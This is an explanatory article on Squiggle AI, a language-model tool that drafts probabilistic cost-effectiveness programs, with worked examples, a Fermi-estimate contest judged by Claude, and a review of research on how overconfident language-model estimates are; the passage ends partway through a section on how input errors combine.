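# Squiggle AI: a language-model tool that drafts probabilistic estimates

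## What Squiggle AI is and how it writes a model

Squiggle AI is a web tool that turns a plain-English question, such as whether a small charity should pay for a piece of office software, into a short computer program that estimates the answer. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen started in 2019, built the tool and announced it on 3 January 2025. A language model, an AI system that produces text or code from a prompt, writes the program in Squiggle, QURI's language for calculating with uncertain quantities. The program runs on Squiggle Hub, the website where people store and share Squiggle programs. Users don't need to know Squiggle, but they can open the code, read the assumptions and change them.

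The tool automates Fermi estimates, which are rough answers to quantitative questions, made by splitting each question into parts that are easier to guess. For example, to estimate what a software subscription is worth to a charity, most people could guess how many hours it saves each month and what an hour of staff time costs, then look up the subscription's price. QURI mainly had cost-effectiveness models in mind, which estimate how much good or how much return a given amount of money or effort produces. Gooen (2025) writes in *Introducing Squiggle AI* that such calculations are regularly used by organisations in the effective altruism community, which tries to direct money and careers by evidence, and in the overlapping rationalist community. He thought these models suited the tool because they address questions ranging from charitable gifts to public policy but share the same sub-calculations.

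In Squiggle, an input can be a probability distribution, which sets out the possible values and how likely each one is. An ordinary spreadsheet cell holds a single number, so a wild guess looks the same as a known price. Squiggle combines distributions mainly by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, runs the calculation with those values, records the answer, and repeats this many times. The answers form a new distribution, from which one can read off an average or a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. *Squiggle Early Access*, QURI's introduction to the language, states that Squiggle does not support Bayesian inference, so the program cannot use observed data to improve the inputs, and a bad guess carries through to the result.

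Squiggle was QURI's second tool of this kind. Gooen had founded Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that works with ranges, in 2016, according to QURI's *About* page. Gooen reports that, with both tools, even highly skilled experts frequently struggled with the basic programming and often made errors in their models. He gives no error counts, so this is an impression from running the tools, though a plausible one. Language models seemed likely to help because Fermi estimates follow simple patterns and draw on common assumptions. Asking Claude or ChatGPT directly had not worked well enough, so QURI spent a few months building software around the language model.

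### A worked example: ten people and Slack Pro

In one launch example, a nonprofit with 10 staff is considering subscribing to Slack Pro, a paid version of a workplace chat program. According to Slack's price list, the free version limits searchable history to 90 days, and the Pro plan removes the limit. The core assumption in Squiggle AI's model was that a searchable history would save users 1 to 4 hours a month, and Gooen gives the resulting return as about 10 times the cost.

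A simplified version of the calculation fits in four lines of Squiggle. The hours come from Gooen's example, and the wage and price are illustrative.

```
hoursSaved = 1 to 4       // per user, per month
hourlyWage = 40           // dollars, illustrative
monthlyPrice = 8.75       // dollars per user, illustrative
hoursSaved * hourlyWage / monthlyPrice
```

The number of staff drops out, because ten users save ten times as much as one and also cost ten times as much.

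The first line estimates the saving as "1 to 4" hours. Squiggle's function reference defines "to" as a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between the two numbers. The endpoints are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so "1 to 4" means a 5% chance that the saving is under one hour and a 5% chance that it is over four. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Guesstimate's *Input types*, a documentation page for the older tool, recommends this shape for quantities that must be positive and probably lie towards the low end of their range, with a long tail of higher possibilities.

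The natural logarithms of 1 and 4 are 0 and 1.386. The centre of the bell curve is halfway between them, at 0.693, which is the logarithm of 2. The median is therefore 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), which is lower than the endpoints' average of 2.5. The long right tail makes the mean a little higher than the median. The middle 90% of a bell curve spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation on the log scale is σ = 1.386 / 3.29 ≈ 0.42. The mean of a lognormal equals its median times e^(σ²/2), here 2 × e^0.089, or about 2.19 hours.

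At $40 an hour, 2.19 hours a month are worth about $87, a return of 10 times the $8.75 price. The 90% interval for the return runs from 4.6 to 18. In a simulation, a draw of 1.3 hours yields a return of 5.9 and a draw of 3.1 hours yields 14.2. The full set of draws gives the distribution of returns.

With a single uncertain input, you could do all this on paper. Simulation becomes useful when there are several. Suppose the wage is uncertain too, and the second line is "25 to 64", which keeps the median at $40. The 90% interval for the return is then about 4 to 21. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a wider range, about 3 to 29, because it assumes that both inputs land at the same extreme together, which independent inputs seldom do. People who multiply ranges by hand tend to miss this.

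The price is correct for monthly billing. Slack charges $8.75 per user per month on monthly billing and $7.25 on annual billing, and it left the Pro plan unchanged when it announced new prices in June 2025, so the figure was right at launch and still is. On annual billing the return rises to about 12. However, Slack offers Pro free to eligible charities with 250 members or fewer, so a real 10-person nonprofit might pay nothing, in which case the return can't be calculated because the cost is zero. The nonprofit would have to pay if it were, for instance, a religious body, a political organisation or a group that tries to influence public opinion, since the programme excludes these.

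With these illustrative figures, the subscription pays for itself if it saves each user 13 minutes a month. A lognormal between 1 and 4 hours gives almost no probability to a saving that small, so under the four lines above the purchase is almost certain to pay for itself. Someone who suspects that nobody at the charity searches old messages will disagree with the first line, and can change it.

### The four stages

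Squiggle AI writes a program in stages rather than requesting a finished one all at once. Gooen describes the tool as a state machine, which is software that is always in one of a fixed set of stages and moves between them by rule. Each stage has its own instructions for the language model.

The first step, generation, runs once and drafts the code from the user's prompt. Its instructions include QURI's Style Guide for readable models. The draft should contain some tests, which are lines that check whether a result is what it should be. In the Slack model, a test might check that the return is never negative.

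Bug fixing starts whenever the code fails to run. Some failures are parsing errors, where the code breaks the language's grammar, such as by missing a bracket. Others are runtime errors, where the calculation fails partway, perhaps because a function received the wrong kind of input. The language model attempts a repair and the software runs the new version. They repeat this until no errors remain. If a later stage breaks working code, the workflow returns to bug fixing.

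Once the code runs, Squiggle AI can check the results in a stage that QURI calls "Update Estimates", and it changes the code if tests fail or outputs look suspicious. If the Slack model put the return on a chat subscription at 100,000 times its cost, for example, Squiggle AI would ideally correct it at this stage. In the "Document" stage, it then brings the code closer to the Style Guide, mostly by improving the notes on variables and on the model as a whole. It sometimes also adjusts the variables or reorganises the code.

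The user sets how many times to run "Update Estimates" and "Document". Both can be set to zero, and Gooen advises starting there. In informal testing, more passes seemed to improve the models "up to some point", which he does not specify.

Bug fixing can stop once the code runs, which a computer can check. Updating estimates has no such stopping point, because no error message appears when an estimate such as 1 to 4 hours is poor. The language model that made the estimate also reviews it, so a user who asks for five passes instead of one gets more scrutiny, but all of it from the same model.

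### Getting a language model to write Squiggle

Language models do not naturally write valid Squiggle. The language is young and needs more troubleshooting than an established one. QURI therefore supplies information about Squiggle along with the question. According to Gooen, the tool keeps about 20,000 tokens of this information in a prompt cache. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, so this is perhaps 15,000 words. With caching, the company running the language model keeps the processed text ready between calls, which makes it cheaper to send the same text repeatedly.

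QURI had been preparing documentation of this sort for some months. Squiggle's *LLM prompt changes* (2024), an August revision to the project's public code, contains a script that joins a set of instructions, the formal grammar, the user guides and the function reference into one file for language models. The script removes page headers, turns interactive examples into plain code, and reduces each function reference entry to a signature (its inputs and outputs), a description and some examples. The instructions tell the language model to write out the entire program, never abbreviate with "...", and avoid constructs that aren't in the documentation, because they will probably fail. They also describe Squiggle as much simpler than JavaScript, presumably because a language model with little knowledge of Squiggle will fall back on the better-known language. The same revision removed an older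 instruction to run the code and confirm that it works, which would fit a design like Squiggle AI's, where the surrounding software runs the code.

Gooen recalls that much of the work went into a big list of the errors that language models commonly make in Squiggle and their solutions. Most of this list is in the prompts. QURI also wrote formal code checks and regular expressions, which are search patterns that find telltale strings of characters. These checks catch the same mistake every time, unlike warnings in a prompt, which the language model may not follow.

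QURI wrote a separate prompt by hand for each of the four stages. One large prompt would have been simpler, but QURI found that language models tended to neglect large portions of very long prompts. A complex program needed several calls in any case, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model in use at launch, often returned no more than about 200 lines at a time. The separate prompts are still long, given the 20,000 tokens of background information. The finding about long prompts comes from the developers' trial and error. QURI had set up no formal evaluation of the tool, largely because of the complexity and expense.

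### The two modes, and the tool at launch

Squiggle AI has two modes. "Create" writes a new model from a question in plain language. "Improve" takes existing Squiggle code, repairs it if it is broken, and makes any changes the user requests. For the Slack question, "Create" would produce the first draft, and "Improve" could then add a missing consideration, such as the time staff spend setting up the paid features. Gooen recommends starting with "Create" and saving "Improve" for the drafts one likes. He also recommends generating 2 to 4 models for each question, because results often vary widely between runs. Users can launch several at once from the same form.

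A workflow is one complete run, from prompt to finished model. While it runs, the page shows its progress through the stages. At the end, the user gets the most recent working version, or the last failing version if the repairs did not succeed. The output stays private unless the user shares it, but QURI's team can read it for diagnostics.

The figures from the tool's launch are no longer current. At that time, every call went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, and cost 1 to 4 cents. A full workflow cost between $0.10 and $0.35, or roughly 5 to 17 calls at Gooen's typical price of 2 cents each. Most workflows took 20 seconds to 3 minutes, and the models they produced were typically 100–200 lines long. QURI covered the cost, but suggested that anyone planning 20 or more runs consider paying through their own Anthropic account.

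Workflows often stalled because the tool had hit a rate limit or there was a problem with the account balance, and the user then had to start a new one. Code had a soft cap of 200 lines, so users had to split larger problems into components of about that size. Complex requests often failed or took several attempts. In Gooen's experience, adding considerations to a cost-benefit analysis usually worked unless some of them required difficult functions. The automatic documentation was decent but weak on plots and diagrams.

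The tool also could not search the web, so any figure the user did not supply had to come from what the language model had learned in training. In the Slack case this affects the price, and even more the charity discount, which changes the whole answer and which a user might not think to mention. Gooen advised doing the research elsewhere, for instance with the AI search engine Perplexity, and pasting the findings into the prompt. In the comments on *Introducing Squiggle AI* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for the tool to do this research itself, and Gooen called that one of the top things QURI was considering.

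### Later language models

QURI has since changed the underlying language models at least twice, first upgrading to Claude Sonnet 3.7. QURI reported on its blog that, in limited experimentation, the new language model could write programs of roughly 500 lines, up from about 200. Much of the old limit therefore came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and not from Squiggle. But a 500-line program gives readers more than twice as much to check, and Gooen had already described making complex models understandable as a significant challenge.

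The second upgrade replaced the language models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Grok Code Fast 1 from Elon Musk's xAI. QURI called the change significant and said its initial testing showed meaningful improvements in code generation. Better code means fewer rounds of bug fixing, but not necessarily better estimates of quantities such as the hours a chat archive saves.

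That appears to have been the last upgrade. QURI moved to maintenance mode in 2026. Squiggle Hub will still receive hosting and security updates but no major changes, according to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. The tool therefore most likely still runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. The Grok option may no longer work, since *AI models*, an online list of current and discontinued language models, marks Grok Code Fast 1 as retired.

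## What users got from it: examples, workshops and a contest

Almost all the public evidence of Squiggle AI's use dates from the months around its launch, when it still ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much of it comes from QURI. Gooen reported at launch that 30 people outside the team had run 168 workflows, which he called modest but promising. That averages five or six runs each, and since he advises running every question two to four times, the average outside user may have asked only two or three questions. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* mentions that researchers still use Squiggle and Guesstimate, but gives no newer count for Squiggle AI.

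The main user was Gooen. He estimated that building a model took him 10 to 30 minutes with the tool, down from 2 to 3 hours. For quick gut-checks, he often used the output without editing it. This is his own account of his work, and he knows Squiggle about as well as anyone, so he can spot a bad line quickly. A newcomer would have to check the output more slowly or not at all.

QURI also held three workshops with about 20 attendees in all, who strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing the code by hand. Writing code by hand in an unfamiliar language is easy to improve on, but Gooen had set out to remove the obstacle of programming, and he seems to have done so for these attendees.

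Some early users commented in public. adnhw had enjoyed using the tool for cost-benefit analyses since hearing Gooen's talk in December. Kaleem was using it to improve the estimates in his research on zakat, the alms that Islam requires. Daniel Hnyk, who had previously pasted Squiggle's documentation into Claude to get usable code, thought Squiggle AI seemed much better. Another user asked about a field that his roommate knew and he didn't, and found that the model's structure made it easy to draw out the roommate's knowledge. None of them reported checking an estimate against a known answer.

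### QURI's published examples

QURI published example models with the launch. It did not edit them by hand, but it typically picked each one from two or three generations, so readers saw the better drafts. Runs of the same question often differ widely.

One example compares restoring Notre Dame Cathedral with giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year lived in full health. The model estimates that $1 billion would produce 8 million QALYs through the malaria charity, at about $125 each, and 9,000 through the cathedral, at about $111,000 each. The core calculation takes 12 lines.

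The model counts the tourism benefits of restoring Notre Dame. Someone who values the cathedral for its history or as a place of worship will object that this misses the point, but they would have to value the restoration at almost 900 times the model's figure to change the result. A tenfold error in either number would not change it, and picking the best of three drafts probably didn't either.

Other examples have no such margin. The favourite example at the workshops, a model of a new bubble tea shop in Berkeley, "usually" shows an expected loss once it includes the risk of failure, so some runs presumably show a profit. Another model estimates a 24% chance within a decade of an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI. Without the discarded drafts, a reader can't tell whether 24% was typical. Gooen called one model clearly overconfident. It estimated that smoking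 brings a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in social capital. He included it because Claude usually refuses such questions when asked directly.

### The bottle-cap rule

After the launch, Gooen offered to run readers' questions through Squiggle AI. One reader asked about an EU directive that aims to reduce litter and protect sea life by requiring caps to stay attached to plastic bottles. The reader wanted estimates of the cost to the drinks industry, the change in littering, and the QALYs that consumers would gain or lose over five years.

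Gooen ran the question several times. In some runs he pasted in only the reader's text, and in others he added research from Perplexity, because Squiggle AI could not search the web. The two published runs that included this research both gave a cost of about €5.1 billion and a gain of 30 to 3,000 QALYs, with each QALY worth roughly €50,000 to €150,000. Even 3,000 QALYs at €150,000 each come to €450 million, less than a tenth of the cost, so both models gave a net loss of around €5.1 billion.

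Gooen tentatively thought this was a reasonable first pass. He trusted the QALY range least, because the models had guessed it directly instead of building it up from parts, and he called it "wildly overconfident" if it was meant to include sea life. It is unclear whether it was, since the reader had asked about QALYs for consumers. If the range leaves sea life out, the calculation omits one of the directive's main purposes, and the net loss is weak evidence about whether the rule is worth having.

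The agreement on €5.1 billion is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both runs were given the same research and may have used the same figure from it.

### Respirators or plans for a pandemic

The most detailed outside case comes from ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to keep people fed and basic services running after a global catastrophe. Denkenberger (2025) and his colleagues wanted to compare two ways of protecting essential workers in an extreme pandemic. One was to stockpile reusable respirators. The other was to research and plan measures that could start quickly after an outbreak, such as germicidal ultraviolet light, air filters and on-site housing. They already thought such planning was probably neglected.

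Squiggle AI produced two models for them. In the one that counted all spending, planning was 34 times as cost-effective as stockpiling, with a range of 8.5 to 140. In the one that counted only philanthropic money, it was 47 times as cost-effective, with a range of 23 to 100. The team supplied no numbers and judged the ones Squiggle AI generated to be reasonably sensible.

Readers can trace the figure of 34 in the published code. At the middle of each range, the stockpile covers about 17 million workers with nearly three respirators each, at $173 apiece, for a total of about $8.5 billion. Planning costs about $170 million, one fiftieth as much. The stockpile is more likely to prevent collapse, at roughly 38% against 26% for planning. Multiplying planning's 50-fold cost advantage by 26/38 gives 34. The probability of a pandemic is the same for both options, so it cancels out.

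The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the cost gap, much of which comes from the prompt. The team told Squiggle AI to include only money spent before the pandemic, because plenty would be available afterwards. So the stockpile's cost includes its equipment, while the plan's cost leaves out the lamps, filters and housing it would need. This is fair for a donor deciding today, provided that money and working factories are available during a very lethal pandemic. On the model's own costs, stockpiling would be as cost-effective as the plan only if the plan had less than a 1% chance of success.

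As a check, the team noted that the biologist Kevin Esvelt had put the cost of an adequate US stockpile at $20 billion, within the model's range of $4 billion to $20 billion. His figure is at the top of that range, so if he is right, the model understates the cost of stockpiling, and planning's lead grows to about 80.

The second model is harder to defend. The team had asked for the probability of preventing civilisational collapse, but this model counts workers' lives saved. It assumes about 50 million essential workers instead of 17 million. None of its inputs separates philanthropic from government money, although that was the only difference between the two requests. The rise from 34 to 47 may be due almost entirely to other differences between the two drafts.

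This second model also contains a test that passes only if planning is more cost-effective than stockpiling. If a draft had favoured stockpiling and the team had switched on the "Update Estimates" stage, which responds to failed tests, Squiggle AI would have treated the result as an error to fix.

ALLFED kept working on the subject. For *Developing Contingency Plans to Protect Vital Sectors in Extreme Pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2026) combined their own Monte Carlo simulations with a literature review and expert interviews. They found that US demand for protective respirators in vital sectors would far exceed stockpiles, and proposed back-up measures much like those in the 2025 prompt. Their findings support the team's view that plans are needed, but the paper does not test the ratio of 34.

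### The $300 contest

In February 2025 QURI offered $300 for the best Fermi estimate. Gooen wrote in *$300 Fermi Model Competition* (2025) that language models had made such estimates much easier, but that few people had taken much advantage of this. Entrants had two weeks and could use any tool or none.

A commenter, Arepo, who had struggled to get any probabilities out of language models, asked for examples of them improving Fermi estimates. Gooen replied that much of the difficulty lies in building a first model and finding ways to break the question down, and that in his opinion language models did both very well. He cited his launch figures as evidence.

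Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the entries, scoring each from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and QURI averaged three runs per criterion. Surprise counted for 40% of the total, and relevance to the rationalist and effective altruism communities, robustness, and model quality counted for 20% each. None of the criteria involved comparing an estimate with a known answer. QURI could deduct points from entries that gamed the judge, but it did not deduct any.

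William Kiely, a reader who had spent 20 minutes trying to work out what QURI wanted, objected to the weight given to surprise. He pointed out that an extreme number might just mean the estimate was wrong. Gooen answered that a model that returns the answer you started with isn't very useful, and that a surprising but poor entry would lose points on the other criteria and get a mediocre score.

QURI first announced a user called kairos_ as the winner. A participant then looked into the scoring software, which QURI had written quickly with AI, and found a calculation error. When QURI redid the scores, another entrant's surprise score rose sharply, and that entrant won. Gooen personally paid kairos_ a $100 second prize.

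The winning entry was a Squiggle model in *Climate Migration's Hidden Innovation Dividend* (dmartin89, 2025). It estimated that climate migrants would generate nearly 300,000 extra patents over 30 years, worth about $148 billion. dmartin89 named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not Squiggle AI, as the tool that helped to write it, and the same language model judged the entry.

Only two of the eight scored entries, ALLFED's and niplav's (2025), used Squiggle AI. Niplav estimated how many person-years people have spent on AI research since 1956. He wrote a first version by hand, then gave it to Squiggle AI with suggested improvements, some from Claude. The final scores come from *Evaluation Results* (2025), QURI's results page.

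| Rank | Entrant | Main tools | Score | Surprise | Relevance | Robustness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dmartin89 | Claude, Squiggle | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| 2 | kairos_ | Chatbots | 7.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | Shankar Sivarajan | Chatbot | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| 4 | Joey Marcellino | Chatbot | 7.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| 5 | Denkenberger | Squiggle AI | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
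| 6 | Steven Byrnes | By hand, Claude | 6.5 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 7 | niplav | By hand, Claude, Squiggle AI | 5.8 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | Shankar Sivarajan | Chatbot | 5.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The scores partly support Kiely's worry. Byrnes estimated that thinking hard for five seconds takes less energy than scratching your nose. He scored lower than niplav on relevance, robustness and quality, but finished one place higher only because he scored better on surprise. If entries had been ranked on robustness and quality alone, niplav would have tied for second.

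The gap at the top is also small. If Claude had given dmartin89 one point less for surprise in two of its three runs, kairos_ would have kept the prize. Variation of that size was normal. ALLFED's entry, for example, got surprise marks of 4, 6 and 6. Claude's comments on that entry were inconsistent too. In one run it recommended adding sensitivity analyses, and in another it praised the entry for including them. In a third comment, it welcomed the model's tests as extra validation but didn't mention that one of them assumed the conclusion.

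The entry from niplav allows a rare comparison between a hand-written model and its Squiggle AI revision. The hand-written model gave 380,000 to 6.3 million person-years, with a mean of 1.5 million. The revision gave 150,000 to 5.4 million, with a mean of 1.7 million. Both ends of the range fell, the lower one by more than half, but the mean changed little.

The revised code runs, but it contains a mistake. When it calculates the number of researchers for 1994 to 2011, it applies normal growth to the second "AI winter", the slump in the field from 1987 to 1993. The number therefore nearly doubles in 1994, then falls by about a third in 2012, the year the model marks as the start of the deep learning revolution. The total is only about 5% too high, because most of the research happened later. One of the model's tests must also fail, because it checks that the number of researchers falls in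 the first AI winter, while the inputs have it growing by about 2% a year. In one of its robustness runs, Claude criticised the model for assuming smooth transitions between periods and gave it 7 out of 10.

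## How accurate language-model estimates are when measured

At launch, Gooen told users not to trust Squiggle AI's default distributions or its key assumptions. The ranges were often highly overconfident, meaning too narrow for their stated confidence level, even though the prompts included warnings against this. The models often left out important considerations, and their results varied from run to run. He based these judgments on experience with the tool. QURI had no measurements of quality, partly because the true answer to a cost-effectiveness question is hard to establish.

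Nobody appears to have published a test of Squiggle AI against known answers since then, but researchers have tested language models, including some that Squiggle AI uses. Their results apply best to a program's inputs, because both require a language model to put a number or range on an uncertain quantity. They apply less well to the finished estimate, which also depends on how the program combines its inputs and on what the user corrects. Language models may well do worse on inputs that, unlike the test questions, have no answer anyone can look up or measure. Many inputs to a cost-effectiveness model are like this, such as the chance that a pandemic plan prevents collapse.

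### A language model writing Squiggle

The closest thing to a test of Squiggle AI is Sentinel's *Questions* (2026), a set of 29 Fermi questions that a language model answers by writing Squiggle code. Sentinel is building a benchmark of such questions and has scored 160 runs against reference calculations with sourced inputs. The model writes its code in a single response, without going through Squiggle AI's stages.

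One question is what fraction of the Grand Canyon the world's annual concrete production would fill. The reference calculation divides about 4.1 trillion kilograms of cement by the 300 to 400 kilograms of cement in a cubic metre of concrete, then by the canyon's official volume, which gives about 0.28%. The language model's code gives about 0.046%, about a sixth of that, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.024% to 0.088%. Even the top of the interval is less than a third of the reference answer.

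The program calculates the canyon's volume from a length, a width, a depth and a factor for the sloping sides, and the result is within 10% of the official figure. Nearly all the program's error comes from one line, which puts the world's concrete production at 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes, while the reference inputs imply about 28 billion. The world produces roughly four billion tonnes of cement, so the language model probably confused cement with concrete. Squiggle AI's bug-fixing stage would not have caught this, because the code runs.

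The language model also used a narrower range in its code than in its written reasoning. The reasoning gave 2 to 8 billion tonnes, to be "more generous with uncertainty", while the code used 2.5 to 7. Neither range comes near 28, but a user who read only the explanation would have thought the program allowed for more uncertainty than it did.

### How close the estimates come

Sentinel's *REALFP* (May 2026) is a broader test of accuracy. It reruns 557 Fermi questions that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2021. The language model gives a single number for each question. An exact answer scores 1, each factor of ten in error lowers the score by a third of a point, and an answer off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

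The average score was 0.606, compared with 0.32 for the best system from 2021, a regression model, and 0.22 for guessing the same constant every time. The median score was 0.737, so half the answers were off by more than 0.79 orders of magnitude, or about sixfold. An error that large would not change the conclusion about Notre Dame and malaria nets, but it would exceed the difference between the options in most closer comparisons.

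Sentinel identifies the language model only as "a frontier LLM", so the score can't be tied to any model that Squiggle AI has used. The questions and answers have also been public for five years, and the model may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate its score. Errors in the answer key would lower it, and Sentinel found cases where the model was right and the reference answer was wrong, including a physics answer that used the wrong formula.

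Scores barely varied with the number of steps in the reference solution, averaging 0.608 for questions with one or two steps and 0.602 for those with five or more. They varied more with the size of the answer, averaging 0.671 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.530 for answers above a billion, and 0.391 for answers below 1. The low average for answers below 1 is a concern for Squiggle users because probabilities fall in that range, but the group has only 53 questions and some of its reference answers may be faulty.

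A single number doesn't show how uncertain an estimate is. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) set a task much closer to writing a line of Squiggle. It asked six language models, including GPT-4, o4-mini and Meta's Llama, to choose a type of distribution and its parameters for each of 178 statistics from three databases covering American health, job listings and company finance. Most of the statistics applied to randomly chosen subgroups, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, so that the models could not simply recall a published figure.

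The researchers compared language models' estimates with averages of a few random records from the same subgroup. They concluded that a model's estimate was about as accurate as an average of five such records, though this varied a lot by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than the five-record average on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the job statistics. It was more accurate than a 30-record average on 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the job statistics. A charity that can ask 30 of its own staff how long they spend looking for old messages should therefore probably prefer their answers to a language model's estimate.

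The estimates were more useful when combined with data. When Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution with the sampled records, the result was usually more accurate than an estimate based on the records alone. In finance, it was more accurate about 70% to 82% of the time. Squiggle can't do this updating, so a user with data would have to do it elsewhere and enter the updated range by hand.

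### How often the ranges hold

The usual test of a set of ranges is its coverage, the share that contain the true value. A set of 90% intervals should have 90% coverage.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 questions from Science Olympiad, a science competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models had to answer with intervals in whole powers of ten. Their 99% intervals contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time.

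Asking GPT-4o-mini for more confidence barely helped. Its coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. The researchers suggest that a language model considers only a random subset of the possibilities each time it answers, and so leaves out the extremes. Consistent with this explanation, coverage rose to 85% at the 90% level and 90% at the 99% level when they built intervals from the probability GPT-4o-mini assigned to each power of ten, instead of using the intervals it wrote. They could not use this method with Claude because Anthropic did not give users access to enough of these probabilities.

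Newer language models are better but still overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven of them on 1,000 numerical forecasting questions drawn from the news, with a search tool for older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the 90% target, with 79.1% of answers falling inside its intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Squiggle AI most likely still uses, covered only 68.0%, even though its intervals were fairly wide. Coverage fell as the numbers grew, with most of the language models covering more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Cost-effectiveness models often include populations and budgets of that size.

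The worst results come from Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven language models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The figure was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model in Squiggle AI's last upgrade.

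Part of this shortfall may come from the wording. At least some of the questions asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a percentage. In a survey report, that phrase refers to sampling error, which can be small even when the person quoting it knows little about the subject. A language model that imitates survey reports will therefore write narrow intervals. Squiggle's "to" doesn't refer to sampling error, but a language model may still write narrow intervals when using it.

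| Study | Language models | Questions | Stated confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Three small ones | 500 Science Olympiad questions | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, mostly recent | 1,000 news forecasts | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, mostly recent | 400 population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |

Changing the prompts and adding more reasoning have done little to improve the estimates. Renda and colleagues tried different instructions, ways of asking for the distribution and amounts of reasoning, and none made a meaningful difference. Gooen had a similar experience with warnings in the prompts. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage by about three points in Qin and Andriushchenko's test, but Hobor and colleagues found no consistent gain from it.

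Web search, which one reader wanted Squiggle AI to have, might not make its estimates more accurate. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, with 25 questions from each of four databases, searching more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error. Searching for a statistic that nobody has published may well turn up a similar but wrong one. Looking up a fact like the price of Slack is easier, and the trial is no reason to stop pasting in such facts.

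A statistical correction called conformal prediction works much better. It uses practice questions with known answers to find out how much wider the intervals need to be. Epstein and colleagues recorded how far each true answer lay outside the language model's interval, found the margin that would have been enough for 99% of the practice questions, and extended both ends of every new interval by that margin. Close to 99% of the new intervals then contained the true answer. At the 99% level, the correction also more than halved the penalty on a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. Hobor and colleagues widened each interval in proportion to its original width, and coverage was close to 95% in most cases.

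The guarantee holds only if the new questions are of the same kind as the practice ones. There are no practice questions for a charity's cost-effectiveness because the true values aren't known, which is also why QURI had no measure of quality. Wages, prices and disease rates do have known values, so QURI or a patient user could test the language model on those and widen the ranges of similar inputs accordingly. The same adjustment would not suit every subject, since the language models in Renda and colleagues' tests were overconfident about company finance but underconfident about jobs.

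### What repeated runs can correct

Gooen advises running each question two to four times. Averaging the results partly cancels any errors that differ between runs, but not errors that all the runs share.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much is shared. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 language models to 529 of the REALFP questions. They measured each error in orders of magnitude and split it into three parts:

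error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the language model's overall tendency to estimate high or low, c is the additional error it repeats on every run of a particular question, and u is the error that varies from run to run. Averaging N runs divides the variance of u by N but doesn't change μ or c.

In the typical language model, c accounted for 90.6% of the variance and u for 9.4%. Averaging four runs leaves 0.906 + 0.094/4, or about 93%, of the variance, so the typical error falls by less than 4%. Averaging 30 answers cut the error by a median of only 1.7% on the researchers' measure, which limits the weight of extreme misses. Faulty reference answers would also look like shared error, but the researchers flagged only 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed little.

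Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In another part of the study, groups of five copies of a language model received each other's answers and revised their own. Their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error barely changed. The agreement between the two bottle-cap models on €5.1 billion would therefore be weak support for that figure even if they had not shared research.

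Combining different language models helped somewhat more. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of just one of them. But no mixture clearly beat the most accurate model, so a user who can choose would do better to use that model than to combine several.

The study tested small, freely downloadable language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and with extended reasoning switched off. Squiggle AI's models are probably much larger, and its runs seem to vary more. In the study, repeated answers to a question tended to be close together, whereas Gooen often saw "very different results". A Squiggle AI run writes a whole program, so runs can differ in which factors they include as well as in the numbers. Nobody has measured how much of the variance in Squiggle AI's error is shared between runs, but if it were only half, averaging four runs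 would cut the typical error by about 21%.

Running the tool several times can also help without averaging the results. Gooen recommended it partly to capture a range of perspectives, and where two programs disagree, the user can see which assumptions need checking. If one run includes the charity discount on Slack and three leave it out, the user should use the run that includes it rather than the average.

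### How overconfident inputs affect the result

A Squiggle program usually multiplies several uncertain inputs, so the accuracy of its result depends on how their errors combine. For example, a program might multiply three independent lognormal inputs, each with a 90% interval whose upper bound is four times its lower bound, like the "1 to 4" hours in the Slack model.

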